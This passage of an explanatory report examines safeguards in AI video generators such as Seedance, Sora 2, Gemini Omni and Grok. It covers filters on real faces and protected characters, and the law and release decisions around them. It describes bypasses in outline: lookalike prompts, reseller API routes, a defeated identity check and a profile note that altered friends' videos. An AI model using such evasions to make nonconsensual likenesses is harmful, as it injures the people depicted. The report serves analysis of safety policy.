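A block on uploaded faces is even simpler, because the filter only has to detect a real face, not identify the person. This also protects people whom no list would include. A video model can't reproduce most private individuals' faces from their names alone, so someone who wants a fake video of a classmate will normally have to upload a photograph. The block protects celebrities less, because the model may be able to reproduce their faces from its training data.

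The block also stops many harmless requests, including those from people who want to animate a picture of themselves or their grandparents. Customers dislike this, which gives companies a commercial reason to relax the block even if it stops attackers. OpenAI relaxed its block within six months of launching Sora 2.

### Lookalikes

Soon after the CapCut rollout, people reportedly got around the new filters with characters that resembled protected ones without quite copying them. The Next Web credits this finding to unnamed "industry observers", who called the results "likeness-adjacent". Atlas Cloud, which makes money when people use Seedance, says a separate test in mid-April similarly found that the filters caught literal requests but missed indirect ones. It calls that test one outlet's snapshot. Neither account includes a success rate.

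The reports are still plausible, because Sora 2 had the same weakness with Hitler and Volodymyr Zelensky. Within days, indirect prompts apparently stopped producing a Zelensky lookalike, so a company can fix this kind of failure, at least for a few very famous people.

Doing it for everyone is harder, because a filter that judges resemblance needs a threshold. Suppose it scores each video from 0 to 100 for similarity to a protected character and blocks anything above 90. A near-copy that scores 75 gets through. Lowering the threshold to 70 would block the near-copy, but also a public-domain vampire that scores 85. Sora refusing Dracula and Seedance allowing lookalikes are opposite errors of this kind, and no threshold removes both. A better filter would give the vampire a lower score, but building one takes more work than changing the threshold.

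Some lookalikes also aren't failures. A villain in black armour who breathes loudly may remind everyone of Darth Vader without infringing any rights, and the rules may well allow him. The legal or technical difference between a lookalike and an exact likeness matters less for real people, because a video can harm Tom Cruise if viewers believe they are watching him, even if the likeness is slightly wrong.

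### Access through other services

The March safeguards belonged to CapCut, only one of the services that offer the model. Atlas Cloud tells developers that its own API route "never depended on CapCut's consumer rollout", but doesn't say which of CapCut's filters, if any, apply there. Similar blocks may apply wherever the model runs, or each seller may set its own.

That route is affordable for someone who wants one particular video and doesn't mind a few refusals. In July, Atlas Cloud was charging about nine cents a second for low-resolution drafts, so 20 attempts at a 15-second clip would have cost about $27.

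VideoAge International reports that the agreement with the MPA covers models offered by TikTok, its American joint venture, CapCut and Dreamina, "among others". Whether the others include independent resellers is unclear. More developers have also gained access since the August test. ByteDance gave 20 leading studios and directors a trial of the 4K version of Seedance 2.5 from 22 October, then opened it to developers generally on 16 November, according to DoNews' *进剧组、入片场、登银幕*, a promotional Chinese article. We can't infer from the August result how that version behaves, or what happens when a developer puts it inside another app.

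Sora 2 may have had a similar gap between its app and its API. If looser rules in the API explain why Zou and colleagues got such different results from the Tow Center for public figures, OpenAI's block on famous faces worked in the app but hardly at all for anyone with a developer account.

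## How disclosures affect release decisions

Besides adjusting its filters, a developer that learns of a jailbreak, or expects one, can admit fewer users, leave out a risky feature, delay the release, or take the product down. Companies have taken all of these four steps with video generators, though they have seldom named a jailbreak as the reason.

### The choices and their costs

Releasing a video generator and fixing problems as they appear brings in customers soonest. This works best for problems that a filter can recognise once someone has pointed them out. For example, OpenAI paused Sora 2's videos of Martin Luther King Jr. 16 days after launch. But King's family had to put up with the videos until then, and the pause didn't remove copies that people had already saved.

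Restricting access gives fewer people the chance to find a flaw or exploit it. If each person has a 1% chance of finding a bypass on the first day, there is about a 39% chance that at least one of 50 invited testers will find one. The company can also watch 50 people closely. But the restriction has to be tight. Sora 2's app required an invitation and still drew a million downloads within days.

Blocking a product in certain countries mostly reduces the company's legal risk. It does less to protect the people who live there, because a user in Texas can still make a video of somebody in London.

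A developer can withhold a feature when no filter could reliably tell acceptable uses from harmful ones, but honest users then lose the feature too. Delaying the whole product gives the developer time to fix known faults and look for others, though it may lose customers to competitors in the meantime. Some faults will still appear only after the public starts using the product.

Withdrawing a video generator stops it from producing new videos and ends the income from it. Some users will move to other generators, and the old clips stay in circulation. A company can't withdraw an open-weight model once it has been released.

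### What Google held back from Omni

When Google launched Gemini Omni Flash on 19 May 2026, it did not let users change what people say in existing footage. Google DeepMind acknowledged in the model card that Omni could do this, but said it was restricting the capability "for now". Google said in *Introducing Gemini Omni* that it was still testing how to offer audio and speech editing responsibly.

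Speech editing would be unusually hard to police. If somebody uploads a genuine interview and changes one sentence, nearly everything in the frame is real and the new words may be innocuous. The edit is harmful because the person never said them, and a filter can't detect that from the video or a transcript. Google avoided the problem by withholding the feature, but this also stops film-makers from correcting misread lines. The model can still edit speech, so the restriction is itself a safeguard that somebody could try to bypass.

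Users could put themselves in videos by making an avatar, a digital double with their face and voice. Nicole Brichtova, a product director at Google DeepMind, said users first had to record themselves speaking a series of numbers, according to eWeek's *Google’s Gemini Omni Wants to ‘Create Anything’ From AI Video Prompts* (2026). For the Gemini app, Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps* adds that the account owner must make the recording, be at least 18 and have a paid plan.

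This closely resembles the Sora 2 check that Reality Defender got past within a day, and 9to5Google described the avatars as taking a cue from Sora. Google may be better at detecting faked recordings, but it doesn't appear to have published test results. The paid account may also deter impostors, because they would leave a payment record.

The avatar check also covers only one way of putting a person in a video. Gemini app users can upload up to five images with a request, and Google's *Generate videos with Gemini Apps* only tells them that they must have the rights to those images. Google blocks uploads of "certain recognizable people", which presumably protects celebrities more than private people. The strictest check therefore applies when a user wants a person's face and voice together, and a private person's photograph seems to get much weaker protection.

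Developers got access to Omni six weeks after its launch. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* dates the developer version to 30 June. Google said at launch that developers would get access "in the coming weeks" and gave no safety reason for the wait. The software may simply have been unfinished. Google's *Start building with Nano Banana 2 Lite and Gemini Omni Flash* said that the model still couldn't process video references correctly and that the API didn't yet support audio references or scene extension.

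The ten-second limit on clips seems to have more to do with computing capacity than with deepfakes, though it could also be mistaken for a safeguard. According to eWeek, Google told reporters that the model could make longer clips and that the limit made it easier to offer Omni to a broad public.

### What versions 1.1 and 1.2 changed

Version 1.1, released on 27 August, let users extend a scene and give new lines to characters in videos that Omni had generated. Google continued to protect the voices in real footage. Developers couldn't add dialogue to an uploaded video in which someone was already talking, and voice editing remained unavailable. If a developer supplied a short clip of a person as a reference, Omni ignored the sound.

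Version 1.2 followed on 5 November. Oberoi describes more natural dialogue, better lip-syncing and editing over several turns, but doesn't mention changing the speech in uploaded footage. Nangia promotes longer clips, better consistency and a lower price. Google would probably have advertised speech editing if it had added it, so the restriction seems to have lasted through both updates.

Google expanded avatars much sooner. On 16 July it brought them to Google Vids, its video editor for workplaces, and kept the verification step, according to Google's *Cast yourself in AI video clips using your personal avatar* (2026). Employers could switch the feature off. Google also promotes sharing an avatar with friends, and the owner decides who may use it and when. The owner can delete the avatar, but Google warns that this doesn't remove videos already published with it.

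Some of the limits depended on where the user lived. When Google introduced avatars in the Gemini app, it didn't offer them in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. People in those places and in some US states also couldn't upload videos for editing. Google doesn't name the states or give a reason. Local law is the obvious explanation, since a jailbreak works the same way everywhere, and states such as Illinois and Texas have laws about collecting facial data.

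### Real people in the first Sora

OpenAI was more restrictive when it released the first Sora in December 2024. It let only a subset of users upload pictures or footage of people, and said it would actively monitor them. Nobody in this trial could upload images of minors. Artists had told OpenAI that animating real people was valuable, but the company thought the potential for abuse was too great to offer the feature to everyone. OpenAI said in *Sora is here* that it would add more users as it improved its protections against deepfakes.

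The Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024) reported that only a few invited testers could make videos of humans. This overstates the limit, because OpenAI restricted uploads of people but still let other users describe an invented adult in text.

| Product | Limits on real people's likenesses at launch | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Sora, December 2024 | Uploads of people for a subset of users, with close monitoring | OpenAI planned to add users gradually |
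| Sora 2, September 2025 | Own likeness through a recorded check; no photorealistic people in image uploads and no video uploads | Photographs of other people from March 2026, if the user attested to their consent |
| Seedance 2.0 in CapCut, March 2026 | No uploads containing real faces | Unclear |
| Gemini Omni Flash, May 2026 | Avatars from the owner's own recording; no speech editing | Avatars in more products; speech editing apparently still withheld |

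OpenAI gradually moved from limiting who could use real people's pictures to asking each user to attest to consent. A company can ask millions of users for an attestation, but it can't watch them all as closely as a small trial group. To limit the harm from users who lied, OpenAI relied on the stricter moderation and compulsory watermarks that SecurityBrief UK describes. The company doesn't appear to have published what it learned from the 2024 trial, which would have helped outsiders judge whether the later, looser rule was safe.

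### What developers say caused their decisions

OpenAI wrote in the system card for the first Sora that jailbreak techniques "sometimes proved effective" against its safeguards and that this let it refine them. The jailbreaks came from red teamers working with the company, so it could act on their findings before the public had access. The link between jailbreaks and the other major decisions is weaker or missing.

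| Decision | Reason the company gave | Link to a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI strengthens the first Sora's filters before release | Red teamers had found gaps | Direct |
| OpenAI limits uploads of people in the first Sora | Potential for abuse | None mentioned |
| OpenAI pauses Sora 2's videos of King | It wanted stronger safeguards for historical figures | Probably none, since ordinary requests worked |
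| ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0's global rollout | Press reports cite copyright complaints | None known |
| Google withholds speech editing in Omni | It needed more testing | None mentioned |
| OpenAI closes Sora | None in its notice; press reports cite computing costs, shifting priorities and declining use | None known |

No developer of a video generator appears to have said that it delayed, restricted or withdrew a product because of a public jailbreak report. Runway, for example, added extra checks for streamed video as part of its own preparations for a new type of model.

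Google launched its avatar check more than seven months after Reality Defender announced that it had bypassed Sora's. Google's staff may well have studied that case, but the only evidence that it influenced them is the timing and the similarity of the two checks.

The timing of a change can also show that a disclosure didn't cause it. Sora 2 had apparently stopped producing lookalikes of Volodymyr Zelensky before NewsGuard published its article about them, so the article can't have prompted the change. OpenAI may have noticed the requests in its own records, heard about the weakness from somebody else, or changed the filter for another reason.

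Companies have good reasons not to say publicly that a jailbreak affected a release decision. Saying so would confirm that the method worked, and it could help someone who later sues. The lack of such statements is therefore only weak evidence that disclosures don't influence releases. Disclosures may still influence decisions a great deal in private, as the red teamers' findings did for the first Sora.

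### Pressure from regulators and courts

The law has had a more visible effect, especially on Grok. On 12 January 2026, during the surge in sexualised images, the British communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X, just after Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. Two days later, X announced limits on editing pictures of real people and said it would also block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear wherever such images were illegal. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January.

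In March, an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop Grok from producing nonconsensual sexual images in the Netherlands, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it failed to comply. Offlimits, the Dutch organisation that brought the case, had reportedly made a nude video of a real person shortly before the hearing, despite xAI's new restrictions. A single example like this can cast doubt on a company's assurance that it has fixed the problem, which may be enough to persuade a judge, even though it can't establish how often a safeguard fails. In November, two US state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over Grok.

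American federal law deals mainly with publication. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such material within 48 hours of a valid request. The law puts more direct pressure on a service with a public feed, such as X, than on a company that only generates a file and hands it to the user. The removal duty took effect on the day Google launched Omni, but nothing besides the date suggests a connection.

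The European Union also regulates the generator. Its AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic video, images and sound in a form that software can detect, starting on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Under a deal that EU negotiators reached in May, providers of systems already on the market got until 2 December. Marking helps people identify a fake, but a sexual deepfake harms the person it depicts even if every viewer knows that it is fake.

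The same deal included a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images or videos of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers tools built for that purpose and systems that lack reasonable measures to prevent it, and the compliance date is 2 December. The requirement for reasonable measures matters more for general video generators, since they are not advertised as tools for sexual deepfakes.

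The effect of a rule requiring reasonable safeguards will depend largely on what counts as reasonable. A filter that blocks 98% of prohibited requests might qualify even though people can still get past it. A company that received a working jailbreak and did nothing for six months would have a harder time defending itself. Disclosures could therefore matter more under such a rule, because a dated report shows when the company knew. But some companies may respond by making reports harder to submit.

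### The argument over releasing first and repairing later

OpenAI defends iterative deployment, its term for combining staged releases, monitoring and repairs based on real use. It launched Sora 2 this way and said it would keep learning from how people used the product. The approach has some merit. Within three days of the launch, Theo Browne discovered that a note in his Sora profile could change his friends' videos. That sort of flaw depends on how several features interact, and a tester working through a list of prohibited requests could easily miss it.

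The argument is much less convincing for the failures that caused the most trouble. A few testers, rather than a million users, could have quickly predicted that people would ask for videos of Pikachu committing crimes or disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., since these were plain requests. Some of the failures also resulted from OpenAI's own opt-out rule for copyrighted characters.

Critics' main objection to releasing an unfinished product and learning from its failures is that those failures can harm people shown in deepfakes, who, unlike users, usually didn't choose to take part. In November 2025 Public Citizen, an American consumer-rights group, demanded that OpenAI withdraw Sora 2. It accused the company of rushing an unsafe product out ahead of competitors and disregarding people's rights to their own likeness.

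OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered the letter publicly. It kept Sora open for another five months and, in March, began letting users animate photographs of other people. When it closed the product, it didn't say the critics had been right.

The two sides agree more than it seems, since developers can learn most of what they want to know from real use without a full public launch. Suppose one request in 1,000 produces a harmful video of a real person, and the company needs two weeks to notice and fix the flaw. In that time, a service with a million requests a day would produce about 14,000 such videos, while a trial with 1,000 requests a day would produce about 14 and still give the company a good chance of finding the flaw.

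A trial that size is poor at finding rarer problems. If the flaw affects one request in 100,000, two weeks of testing has only about a 13% chance of producing at least one example. Invited users may also behave better than the public, particularly if they know the company is watching. So developers are right that some failures will appear only after a wide release.

That supports a gradual launch in which the riskiest features open last, much as OpenAI planned in 2024 for uploads depicting people. It doesn't justify giving everyone that feature on the first day and relying on the people depicted to report problems, because they may not know the video exists.
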